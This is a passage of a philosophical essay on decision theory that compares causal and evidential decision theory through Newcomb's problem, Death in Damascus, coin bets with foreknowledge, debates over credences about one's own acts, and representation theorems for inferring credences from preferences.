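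It is debatable whether these additions are credences. A follower of CDT in the example says the probability that the opaque box would be full if she were to one-box is 0.5, and a follower of TDT says it is 0.99. But they agree about how often the box is full among one-boxers and among two-boxers, and nothing they could find by opening boxes would show either of them to be wrong. They differ over what to hold fixed when they imagine another choice. Joyce similarly describes the dispute between EDT and CDT as one about the right "epistemic perspective" for evaluating acts. Anyone who thinks there are facts about what would have happened will want to say that the two choosers have different beliefs about those facts. Even so, the choosers have the same credences about the coin, the acts and the contents of the box.

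### Can a follower of EDT leave well alone?

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives a different argument against shared credences. He argues that followers of EDT can't make certain ordinary inferences. In his example, a computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that trying to fix it will make it less likely to work, so she should leave it alone.

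Vassend reads "won't change how likely it is to work" in EDT's terms as P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and the other premise as P(works | try to fix) < P(works). These conflict because a person's unconditional credence that the computer will work is an average of her credences conditional on each act, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose that act. The average can't equal one of these conditional credences when all the others are lower, unless that one has all the weight. Vassend does not assume that people have credences about their own acts, only that their other credences are consistent with having some. But his proof leaves out the case where someone is certain to leave the computer alone, in which both premises can hold. Followers of EDT who define conditional probability as a ratio can't appeal to this case, since such a person would have no credence conditional on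 trying to fix it.

A follower of CDT who uses Pearl's *do* operation can keep both premises. For her, doing nothing leaves the original distribution unchanged, and interfering replaces it with a new one. Suppose a coin flip sets one part of a machine, a second part copies the first 90% of the time, and the machine works when the two match. If she leaves the machine alone, it works with probability 0.9. If she sets the second part herself, the probability falls to 0.5, whichever position she chooses.

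A follower of EDT can still reach the right decision by saying that leaving the computer alone *raises* the probability that it works. Vassend thinks this comes at a price. If the computer has failed about once every three weeks, the natural credence that it will get through next week is 2/3. Suppose that trying to fix it would lower this to 1/3 and that its owner is 10% confident that she will try. Her unconditional credence is then

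0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

and no longer matches the record.

But a follower of CDT who has those act credences must take the same average to obey the probability calculus, so her credence that the computer will work next week should also be 0.63. She has a second distribution to reason with, but it doesn't change her opinion about the computer. The record comes from weeks in which nobody interfered, so it is evidence about how the computer behaves when left alone, and a follower of EDT can set P(works | leave alone) at 2/3. In the example of the coin that nobody flips unless a woman gambles, her credence in heads also differed from her credence in heads given a bet. The first was 0.4 and the second was 1/2.

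Vassend would object that a follower of EDT isn't entitled to reach her conditional credences by causal reasoning. If she were, he says, she could choose conditional credences that made EDT agree with CDT in every case, and the two theories would no longer differ. If he were right, people with the same evidence would have to hold different credences depending on their decision theory. But using causal knowledge doesn't let her choose her credences freely. A follower of EDT who knows exactly how Newcomb's predictor works, and knows that her choice has no effect on the box, must still be 99% confident that the box is full given that she one-boxes, because the predictor is right 99% of the time. She can't set that credence at 0.5 to match CDT, so she still one-boxes.

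## Beliefs about one's own choice

In the table for Newcomb's problem, the chooser gave each option a credence of 1/2. Someone who knows which decision theory she follows is rarely that unsure. A convinced follower of CDT expects to take both boxes, and a convinced follower of EDT expects to take one. Let p be a person's act credence for one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate about both kinds of chooser, her credence that the opaque box is full is

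P(full) = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

A follower of CDT who is sure that she will two-box has a credence of 0.01 that the million is there, while a follower of EDT who is sure that she will one-box has a credence of 0.99. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes the first as thinking that her box is empty and the second as thinking that hers is full of money.

Their conditional credences are still the same, 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. (If these are ratios, neither chooser can be completely certain what she will do. But with a p of 0.001, the follower of CDT still has a credence of only about 0.011 in the million.)

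### The bystander test

We can tell whether the two choosers follow different rules of belief or just have different evidence by asking what a bystander would think. Suppose she knows that half the people who face the boxes are convinced followers of CDT and the other half of EDT. Her credence that the next person's box is full is 1/2. It falls to 0.01 if she learns that this person follows CDT, and rises to 0.99 if she learns that the person follows EDT. She agrees with each chooser about that chooser's box, whichever theory she follows herself. If CDT came with its own standards of belief, a bystander who followed CDT should disagree with the follower of EDT. So the evidential claim is true here, and the case doesn't support the normative claim.

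A credence in a coin flip can depend on someone's decision theory in the same way. In a game that Weatherson describes, a fair coin lands and only the chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has almost certainly predicted what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. On heads, the payoffs favour "Up" under every theory. On tails, her expected payoffs are:

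| | Demon predicted "Up" on tails | Demon predicted "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT expects the demon to have predicted correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". Gallow defends a version of CDT in which the agent compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, so a follower of his theory says "Up". Someone who hears "Up" should therefore be almost certain that the coin landed heads if the speaker is known to follow EDT, but should keep a credence of 1/2 in heads if the speaker is known to follow Gallow's theory.

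Weatherson says that the choosers in his game have the same beliefs on tails whichever theory they follow, but this seems right only before they foresee their own choices. A follower of EDT who expects to say "Down" should expect the demon to have predicted "Down", while a follower of Gallow's theory should expect the opposite. But this difference in belief doesn't explain why they choose differently, since neither uses her credence about her own choice to compare the options.

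### The case against act credences

All this assumes that a person can have a credence about what she will do. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she should have one while she is still deciding. Other people may predict her choice, and Levi allows her to predict her own later choices.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, equates a credence with a fair betting rate, which is the fair price of a bet divided by its prize. Suppose a woman is choosing between red wine and white and prefers red. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she chooses red. Even at a price of $1, buying the ticket and choosing red leaves her no worse off than choosing red without it. Her fair betting rate is therefore 1, and so is her credence that she will choose red. Levi also holds that an option is not open to someone who is certain that she won't take it. White is then not an option,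 so the rule that tells her to choose red has nothing to rule out. But rules of rational choice should sometimes rule out an open option, so Levi concludes that she should have no act credences. He says that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, not that having them would be contradictory.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that the woman's willingness to buy the ticket and choose red doesn't show that she would buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she will choose red, buying it risks $1 for no possible gain. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that the wine and the ticket are both hers to choose, so there is no room for such doubt. That seems right, but then the $1 price reflects her power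 to make the ticket pay, so it is a poor guide to how likely she thought red was before the offer.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, denies that credences are the same as betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. He also denies that the woman must be certain she will choose rationally. Even if she were, she might not yet have worked out which choice is rational. And someone who is certain that she won't choose white can still choose it. Hájek adds that if the two wines are equally good and the woman lets a fair coin decide, her credence that she will drink red should be 1/2. Levi could reply that by then she has stopped deliberating about the wine.

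Spohn's 1977 betting argument is that the odds don't determine whether someone will bet on her own act. Suppose white wine is worth 4 units less to her than red. If a ticket on white costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 is more than the 4 she loses by drinking white, so she buys the ticket and drinks white. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but she declines it because the net gain is only 2. So she has no betting rate for white, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will drink white either. Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is certain to drink white once she has the first ticket. A weaker version assumes only that the offer makes white more likely, but it would also rule out credences about which wine she will drink next week.

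Rabinowicz eventually grants that people have no ordinary betting rates for their present options, and he concludes that credences and betting rates can differ. In principle, an unusual bet could still measure an act credence. The woman commits to either buying or selling, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks the white wine. She has no idea which the other party will demand, so the bet gives her no motive to drink either wine. If her credence in white is 0.3, buying at price C is worth 3 − C dollars to her and selling is worth C − 3. If she judges the commitment by the worse of these two values, she will accept it only at $3. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about what the other party will do.

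Spohn also argues, more simply, that act credences are useless because a person chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the reply that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is indeed always bad reasoning, but that act credences do no harm as long as the formula for expected utility doesn't include them. Joyce, who also opposes Levi, thinks that beliefs about our own acts do nothing to justify those acts, but that human agency would make no sense without such beliefs.

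Rabinowicz adds that a person can save effort by giving little thought to options she is unlikely to take. And if she had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, starting to deliberate doesn't discredit it. Spohn responded that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate. That answers the point about saving effort, but it doesn't explain why she should discard a credence she still has evidence for.

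### What follows for the prediction

Without an act credence, the chooser in Newcomb's problem can't have a credence that the box is full. If she had one, she could work out her act credence from it:

p = (P(full) − 0.01) / 0.98

On Levi's and Spohn's view, she therefore has only the conditional credences, 0.99 and 0.01, until she decides. Hájek finds it implausible that lacking credences about one's own choice would leave one without credences about so much else. For example, someone who expects her twin to choose as she does would have no credence about the twin's choice either.

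A follower of EDT can do without act credences if she treats her conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. A follower of CDT then lacks the weights her formula needs, though in Newcomb's problem she can still say that two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains.

Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the proportion of its predictions that come true. Suppose that 99% of each kind of prediction come true, but the predictor predicts one-boxing only 10% of the time. Then only about 92% of one-boxers find the million. To work out that figure, the chooser needs a credence about the prediction, which gives her a credence about her own act. But if we state the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers, as above, she starts with the figures that EDT requires.

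None of this affects the chooser's credence that an independent coin lands heads. That credence is 1/2 given either act, so it is compatible with any credence the chooser has about which act they will choose, or with having none.

### Death in Damascus

A follower of CDT two-boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever her act credence is, but her choice depends on it in *Death in Damascus*, a case that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will wait for him there.

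Suppose Death's predictions are 99% accurate, and the man assigns value 1 to surviving and 0 to dying. If a is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be there is 0.01 + 0.98a. Under CDT, staying in Damascus therefore has value 0.01 + 0.98a, and going to Aleppo has value 0.99 − 0.98a. CDT's formula has no term for a itself, but it uses his credence about where Death will be, which depends on a.

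Joyce holds that the man shouldn't simply act on his first calculation. Under a principle quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, a person should act on an assessment only if it accounts for all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. The man's own leaning is such evidence, because it gives him information about where Death is.

Brian Skyrms had already modelled deliberation as a repeated revision of act credences. The man works out the value of going to each city and the *status quo* value, which is the average of the two weighted by his act credences. He then raises his credence that he will go to whichever city is better than the status quo. Suppose he adds the difference in value to that credence and rescales so that his act credences sum to 1. The table below shows the first few rounds if he starts out 60% confident that he will go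 to Aleppo. The last column is his credence about a fair coin that he tossed this morning and hasn't looked at.

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.402 | 0.598 | 0.5 |
| 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.5 |
| 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.5 |

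At first he leans towards Aleppo, so he thinks Death is probably there, which makes Damascus look better. As he becomes less confident that he will go to Aleppo, it looks less dangerous. The process settles when he has credence 1/2 that he will go to each city and credence 1/2 that Death is in Aleppo, and the cities look equally good.

In his version of the theory, from *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius treats the final act credences as a "mixed decision", at which rational deliberation ends. Joyce thinks that the man may then pick either city. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on a wrong calculation of expected utility in many such cases, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's. Schwarz doubts that ending in uncertainty is always wise. He imagines that Death is only 60% accurate, but that Death's sister will kill the man if he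 ends up unsure what he will do. The man should apparently commit to one city, even though the other will look better as soon as he does.

### Does the decision rule fix the credence?

Someone who holds the normative claim can point out that the man has received no new outside evidence. He reached a credence of 1/2 about Death's whereabouts by repeatedly applying a causal decision rule, and the theory treats his deliberation as unfinished at any other credence. A follower of EDT would not deliberate this way. She has a 1% chance of surviving given either city, so she is indifferent. If she knows that she breaks ties by staying in Damascus, she should be 99% confident that Death is there.

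But the decision rule changes only the man's credence about what he will do. He calculates his credence about Death from that, with the same conditional probabilities as everyone else. A bystander who could follow his thoughts would also arrive at a credence of 1/2, even if she followed EDT.

The rule also does not always lead to a single credence. Weatherson's game shows this when the coin has landed tails and the demon is treated as perfectly accurate. If u is the chooser's credence that she will say "Up", then "Up" is worth 40 − 6u and "Down" is worth 44 − 22u, and the two are equal when u is 1/4. If she starts above 1/4, "Up" looks better and she becomes more confident that she will say it, but if she starts below 1/4, she moves towards "Down". So two people who follow the same rule from different starting credences can become certain that they will make opposite choices.

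Even the figure of 1/2 in the Damascus case depends on the man's wants. Suppose that he minds the ride to Aleppo, and that it costs him 0.1 on the same scale. The cities are now equally good when

0.99 − 0.98a − 0.1 = 0.01 + 0.98a

which makes a about 0.449 and his credence that Death is in Aleppo 0.45. It would be absurd for a dislike of riding to be evidence about an ordinary coin. Here it is evidence, because it affects what he is likely to do and Death has predicted what he will do. If Death had instead tossed a fair coin to choose a city, the man's credence that Death was in Aleppo would stay at 1/2 throughout, and he would simply stay at home.

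The two sides still disagree about how the man should revise his credences about what he will do. Suppose he has faced many dilemmas like this one and has nearly always stayed where he was. A bystander who knew this would expect him to stay in Damascus, whatever the equilibrium is. If he should rely on his record too, his decision rule affects his beliefs about his choice only to the extent that he has reason to think he follows it.

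*Prediction and Decision* (2026) supports a different answer. It treats a decision as already a view of one's future, which a person may form directly from her reasons for acting, without evidence that she is likely to act that way. She is entitled to rely on her own agency in this way until something shows her wrong. On this view, someone who decides to take both boxes for the extra $1,000 may believe on that basis that she will take them, and then infer that the opaque box is empty. A bystander would need evidence about her to reach the same belief. Decision theory would then affect what she may believe about her own act, and so her credence in anything correlated with it. But the man in Damascus has a long record of staying put, which seems like the sort of evidence that could show him wrong about himself. Even if he may ignore that record, his credence about the coin he tossed this morning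 stays at 1/2.

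## A fair coin that is correlated with the bet

The man in Damascus could ignore the coin he had tossed that morning, because it was unrelated to where he went. Now suppose the coin is correlated with the choice. A woman can bet on a coin that someone will toss at noon whether or not she bets. She wins $1.20 if it lands heads and loses $1 if tails. She is certain the coin is fair. But a source she trusts completely tells her that 90% of the people who bet on heads in this game see tails, and that this figure will include her if she bets. For people who decline, the coin lands heads half the time. Neither her bet nor the coin influences the other, and they have no common cause.

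If she weights the outcomes by the chance of heads, the bet is worth

0.5 × $1.20 − 0.5 × $1 = +$0.10

If she uses the source's figure for people who bet, it is worth

0.1 × $1.20 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.78

### Her credence before, during and after the choice

Her credence in heads is 0.1 given that she bets and 0.5 given that she declines. If b is her credence that she will bet, her unconditional credence in heads is

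P(H) = 0.1b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.4b

Before she has thought about the offer, b might be 0.5, which makes her credence in heads 0.3. If she starts leaning towards betting and b rises to 0.8, her credence in heads falls to 0.18. Once she has decided, it is 0.1 if she is going to bet and 0.5 if she isn't. When she sees the coin, it becomes 1 or 0. Her decision theory affects these numbers only by making her more or less likely to bet, as in Newcomb's problem. Levi and Spohn would say that she has only the two conditional credences until she decides.

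A credence of 0.1 in heads may seem odd when one is certain that the coin is fair. Lewis's Principal Principle permits it only if the source's report is inadmissible evidence.

### Is the report admissible?

Suppose first that the source knows only about the past and reports that, of 100 people who have already bet, 90 saw tails. This report is admissible, like the record of earlier tosses in Lewis's questionnaire, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 even if she bets.

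Now suppose that the source has a crystal ball and that she will be one of the 100. The report is then partly about how her own toss will land, so it is inadmissible. She has no reason to think she will be one of the ten whose coins land heads, so her credence in heads given that she bets should be 0.1. Lewis in 1994 called it an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of 1/2 in heads for a coin that one knows is fair and will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses.

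In ordinary life she would doubt that the coin was fair. The chance that exactly 90 of 100 fair tosses land tails is about 1 in 70 million billion, so even if she had only slightly suspected that someone rigs the toss against bettors, rigging would become the best explanation. Her credence in heads given a bet would still be about 0.1, but she would now think that betting influences the toss, so followers of CDT and EDT would both decline. The case tests the two theories only if she is certain that the coin is fair and that her bet doesn't influence it.

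### Price's coin game

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2012) argues that Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence conflicts with his causal decision theory. In his example, God offers someone a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a wrong bet costs nothing. Satan truthfully adds that on the future occasions when this person bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Based on the coin's 50% chance of heads, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25, but based on Satan's information, they are worth $1 and $49.50.

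If the person has to bet, her unconditional credence in heads is 0.01, so CDT can use it and recommend tails. If she may also decline, Satan's information gives her only a credence *conditional on betting*. Lewis insisted that CDT use unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses, since using conditional ones would turn CDT back into EDT. Price takes her unconditional credence in heads to be 0.5 in this version, so CDT tells her to bet on heads. He concludes that Lewis has three options, all bad. Recommending heads in both versions ignores the inadmissible evidence, and recommending tails in both goes against CDT. Recommending tails when she must bet and heads when she may decline makes her choice depend on whether she has an option that nobody would want.

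This trilemma depends on her unconditional credence in heads being 0.5. If b is again her credence that she will bet, her unconditional credence in heads is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). Betting on tails is better when this is below 1/3, so when b is above about 0.34. She has no reason to decline a free bet, so b should be close to 1, and a follower of CDT can bet on tails in both versions. Price could reply that she has no credence about her choice while she deliberates, since he agrees that deliberation crowds out prediction. But then it is hard to see how she could have an unconditional credence of 0.5 in heads.

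### Rabinowicz and centred chances

Price's calculation treats "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" as the dependency hypotheses, but for an untossed coin Lewis's hypotheses are about chances, as with the $40 ticket. The woman with the $1.20 bet could therefore average over heads and tails using either the chance or her credence given the bet. The two methods give the same result unless she has news from the future. Lewis set such cases aside and called them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

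In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) published parts of his 1982 correspondence with Lewis about these cases. Lewis's example was a soldier who can spend all his money on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly raise his chance of surviving, but he has reliable news from the future that he will survive. He doesn't learn from it whether he bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational.

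Rabinowicz proposed that CDT use *centred chances*, which take into account what happens after the choice. Suppose someone can bet that a fair coin will land heads three times in a row. The chance of winning is 1/8 at first, 1/4 after one head and 1/2 after two. If the third toss lands tails, the chance falls to 0. The centred chance is the final value, which here is 0. It is also 0 if the person declined the bet, provided the tosses would have gone the same way.

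For the $1.20 bet, the centred chance of heads is 1 if the coin will land heads and 0 if it will land tails, whether or not the woman bets. She doesn't know which it is, so she averages over the two using her unconditional credence. The proposals then give these values:

| Rule | Weight on heads | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.1 | −$0.78 |
| Lewis's formula with credence given the bet | 0.1 | −$0.78 |
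| CDT with ordinary chances | 0.5 | +$0.10 |
| CDT with centred chances | 0.5 − 0.4b | $0.10 − $0.88b |

A case in Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2021) shows what is wrong with using ordinary chances. A bettor can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle has announced that it will land tails. The expected gain, weighted by the chance of heads, is $25, so CDT with ordinary chances recommends buying the ticket. Gallow calls this terrible advice. He agrees with Rabinowicz about where the mistake lies, and holds that whatever is causally independent of a choice would be the same whichever option one took. The coin will land tails whether or not the bettor buys the ticket, so buying it would lose her $50, and CDT doesn't require her to ignore the oracle.

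With centred chances, the $1.20 bet looks worth taking only while the woman's credence that she will take it is below about 0.11. If she becomes certain that she will bet, she values the bet at −$0.78. If she becomes certain that she will decline, she thinks she is giving up a bet worth $0.10. A follower of EDT values it at −$0.78 in both cases. The woman's evaluation changes with her credence about her own choice, as the man's did in Damascus. Gallow thinks this sensitivity is a real problem for CDT, but an old one that doesn't depend on foreknowledge.

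The soldier's choice is similar. Rabinowicz assigns survival a value of 100 and poverty a value of −10, and supposes that armour raises the chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3. Under EDT, the soldier should not buy the armour, because he is certain to survive either way. Under CDT with ordinary chances, he should buy it. With centred chances, he should buy it only if his credence that he will do so is above 13/30. His credence matters because, if he expects to buy the armour, he thinks he may owe his survival to it.

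Another advantage, according to Rabinowicz, is that credences and expected chances match again. Given that the woman bets, her credence is 0.9 that the centred chance of heads is 0 and 0.1 that it is 1. The expected chance is therefore 0.1, which is also her credence in heads. But if her bet doesn't influence the coin, the centred chance of heads is simply 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it doesn't. The match is therefore automatic, and she can't use it to work out what her credence should be, as she ordinarily could with a known chance of 1/2. Rabinowicz also admits that his definition fails for some infinite sequences. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the chance of at least one head stays at 1 even if heads never comes up.

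A follower of TDT would ask whether the toss depends on what her decision procedure returns. The source saw the future and didn't simulate her reasoning, so she would presumably treat the coin as a follower of CDT does.

### A coin in place of the predictor

The disagreement between CDT and EDT is harder to avoid in another of Price's games. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. A clear box contains $1,000. Satan's crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both.

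The payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box. A follower of CDT takes both, whatever her credence about her own choice. She can still accept that the coin will almost certainly land tails if she one-boxes.

Price thinks she should follow the evidence here too. He imagines a "Mad-Dog Objectivist" who always bets on heads in the free game because the chance is 1/2. The Objectivist keeps losing and says that the rewards go to the irrational. Lewis would reject this attitude to chance. Price argues that two-boxers take the same attitude to causation and have no independent argument for letting causal beliefs override the evidence.

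The comparison is unfair to two-boxers in one respect. The Mad-Dog Objectivist either has the wrong credence in heads or ignores the right one when he bets on heads. A two-boxer has the right credences and uses them, but she denies that a correlation is a reason to give up $1,000 when doing so won't affect the coin.

Gallow supports her with another example. A woman and her sister each have a parcel from Santa, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. The woman is about to put a sticker on one of the parcels, and an oracle tells her that the parcel with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. If she wants the toy, EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own parcel, even if she has to pay to do so. Anyone who had looked inside the parcels would see that the payment was wasted, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. A follower of EDT can reply, correctly, that the onlooker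 has evidence the woman lacks. But the woman knows in advance that the onlooker would call the payment a waste whatever the parcels contained.

### Has the chance changed?

Ned Hall would describe these cases differently. He compares chance to an expert at judging what evidence supports, so no evidence is inadmissible. If the source is right about the $1.20 bet, the chance of heads is 0.1 given the woman's bet and the source's statement.

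Price extends this idea to causation. Causes ordinarily raise the chances of their effects, so if betting changes the chance of heads, he suggests, we can say that the coin depends causally on the bet. On this view, which he calls EviCausalism, one thing depends causally on another when an expert deciding whether to bring about the second would treat it as evidence about the first. CDT then gives the same advice as EDT, to decline the $1.20 bet and take only the opaque box. Price and Liu (2018) use this argument against causal theorists in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*. Causal theorists already agree that one-boxing is right if giving up the $1,000 causes the million to be there, so they need a reason not to describe the case that way.

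In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) answer that it is coherent to keep two-boxing even with foreknowledge. They object that Price makes causal dependence sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. In their view, people who miss out on riches by following their own decision theory may look absurd, but that doesn't make them irrational.

For the $1.20 bet, the positions compare as follows:

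| | Chance of heads if she bets | Credence in heads given that she bets | Does the bet influence the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Hall's chance with Price's causation | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Mad-Dog Objectivist with a credence fixed by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The causal theorist answers Price that both sides accept the credence of 0.1 and disagree only about whether it should guide the choice. Gallow's version of CDT fits this answer. Price's proposal removes the disagreement about what to do by changing what counts as a chance and a cause, but it leaves the credence at 0.1. Price himself says that Hall and Lewis agree about which credences are rational. Only the Mad-Dog Objectivist has a different credence, and he gets it by disregarding inadmissible evidence, which CDT doesn't tell anyone to do.

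## Credences inferred from choices

In the cases so far, the story supplied each person's credences. An observer who sees only a person's choices has to infer her credences from them, and according to the measurement claim, his answer depends on which decision theory he assumes she follows. The methods for doing this go back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s.

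The simplest method infers credences from prices. For example, the most that the woman would pay for her friend's $100 ticket revealed a credence of 1/2 in heads. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that anyone who prices bets by expected value will pay up to $1 times her credence in a claim for a ticket that pays $1 if that claim is true. De Finetti instead defined a person's credence as the price at which she would take either side of such a bet.

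Credences inferred from prices are unreliable when money is a poor measure of what someone wants. In the chapter's example, a person with no money needs $1 for the bus late on a cold night. A stranger offers her either $1 or a coin flip that pays $2.02 on heads, and she takes the dollar. An observer who counted in dollars would conclude that her credence in heads was below about 0.495. But $1 is worth 100 units of utility to her and $2.02 is worth 102, so her choice shows only that her credence is below about 0.98.

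Ramsey's solution was to measure beliefs and wants together. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* describes it as still unsurpassed in many ways. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday than a bicycle and doesn't care for its own sake how a certain coin lands. An observer offers her two gambles. One gives her the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails, and the other gives her the bicycle on heads and the holiday on tails. If she is indifferent between them, then

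c · h + (1 − c) · b = c · b + (1 − c) · h

where c is her credence in heads, and h and b are the utilities of the holiday and the bicycle. Since h and b differ, c must be 1/2. The observer can now use the coin to build a utility scale, because a sure prize that she likes exactly as much as either gamble must lie halfway between the bicycle and the holiday. With a fine enough scale he can measure her other credences. If she would just be willing to swap a sure prize of utility 30 for a gamble worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.3.

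### Three representation theorems

Representation theorems extend this method to all of a person's preferences at once. Such a theorem shows that if her preferences meet certain conditions, some pair of probability and utility functions fits them. A typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause, which specifies which other pairs of functions would fit equally well.

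In Savage's theorem, a person ranks acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she is more confident of rain than of heads. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* traces the uniqueness of the probabilities in theorems like Savage's to this ordering by confidence. Exactly one probability function fits the ordering, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

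But Savage's theory requires preferences over many imaginary acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't affect the weather, yet the person must say how much she would like the gamble. In the theory of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what. She ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", by how much she would like them to be true. The value of the swim is the average of its value with cramp and its value without cramp, weighted by how probable each is given that she swims. This is EDT's formula, and it applies to every proposition, including those about acts.

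Bolker's axioms include a test for equal probability. It applies to two incompatible propositions, A and B, that an agent likes equally, and a third, C, that is incompatible with both and that she likes more. If she likes "A or C" exactly as much as "B or C", A and B are equally probable. If A were more probable than B, she would like "A or C" less than "B or C", because C would be less likely to be the true one. The test requires her to like A and B equally, so it can't directly compare heads with tails when she has bet on heads.

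Causal decision theorists lacked a satisfactory theorem of their own for some time. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) reviews two earlier attempts. Gibbard borrowed Savage's theorem and added the conditions that the person is certain what each act would lead to in each state and certain that her acts make no difference to the state. A bet on a coin that has already landed meets both conditions, but the theorem still requires Savage's imaginary acts. Armendt's version requires an act that could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life and a thousand years of peace and happiness, and Joyce doubts that such an act exists.

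Joyce's own theorem starts from two rankings of propositions under various suppositions, one by how likely a person finds them and one by how much she wants them. Given Joyce's axioms, exactly one probability function fits these rankings. Adding the condition that supposing something works like learning it gives EDT, while adding conditions that make the suppositions follow her causal beliefs gives CDT. Both theories give her the same credence in heads when nothing is supposed.

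| Theorem | What the person ranks | Further input | Are her probabilities unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Acts that assign outcomes to states | An outcome is equally good in every state | Yes |
| Jeffrey and Bolker, for EDT | Propositions, including her own acts | None | Only if utility has no upper or lower limit |
| Joyce, for CDT or EDT | Propositions under suppositions | A ranking of how likely propositions are | Yes |

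Joyce gets this uniqueness by not inferring credences from choices alone. In his proof, the ranking of likelihoods determines the probabilities, and the preferences are needed only for the utilities. Joyce endorses this because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. But an observer who uses his theorem must already know that the woman finds heads and tails equally likely.

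### One set of preferences, two credences in heads

Without such a ranking, Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem can leave a person's credence in a coin flip open. Suppose a woman has a bet that gains her one unit of utility on heads and loses her one on tails, and that nothing else matters to her. Her credence in heads is 1/2, so P(H) = 1/2, V(H) = 1 and V(T) = −1. Now replace her probabilities and values by

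P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + V(X)/2)

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + V(X)/2)

for every proposition X. The results for the coin are:

| | P | V | P · V | P′ | V′ | P′ · V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

Under the new numbers, she is 75% confident of heads and minds losing three times as much as she enjoys winning. Her bet is worth 0 under both sets of numbers.

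The new functions fit all her other preferences too. P′(X) equals P(X) plus half of P(X) · V(X). Both terms add up over incompatible propositions, so P′ obeys the rules of probability. The product of probability and value hasn't changed, so V′ still averages as EDT requires. As long as every value of V is above −2, V′ rises whenever V rises, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

If we replace the 1/2 in the rule with another number k between −1 and 1, P′(H) becomes (1 + k)/2. With k = 0.98, her credence in heads is 99% and the value of tails is −50. Her preferences therefore fit any credence in heads strictly between 0 and 1.

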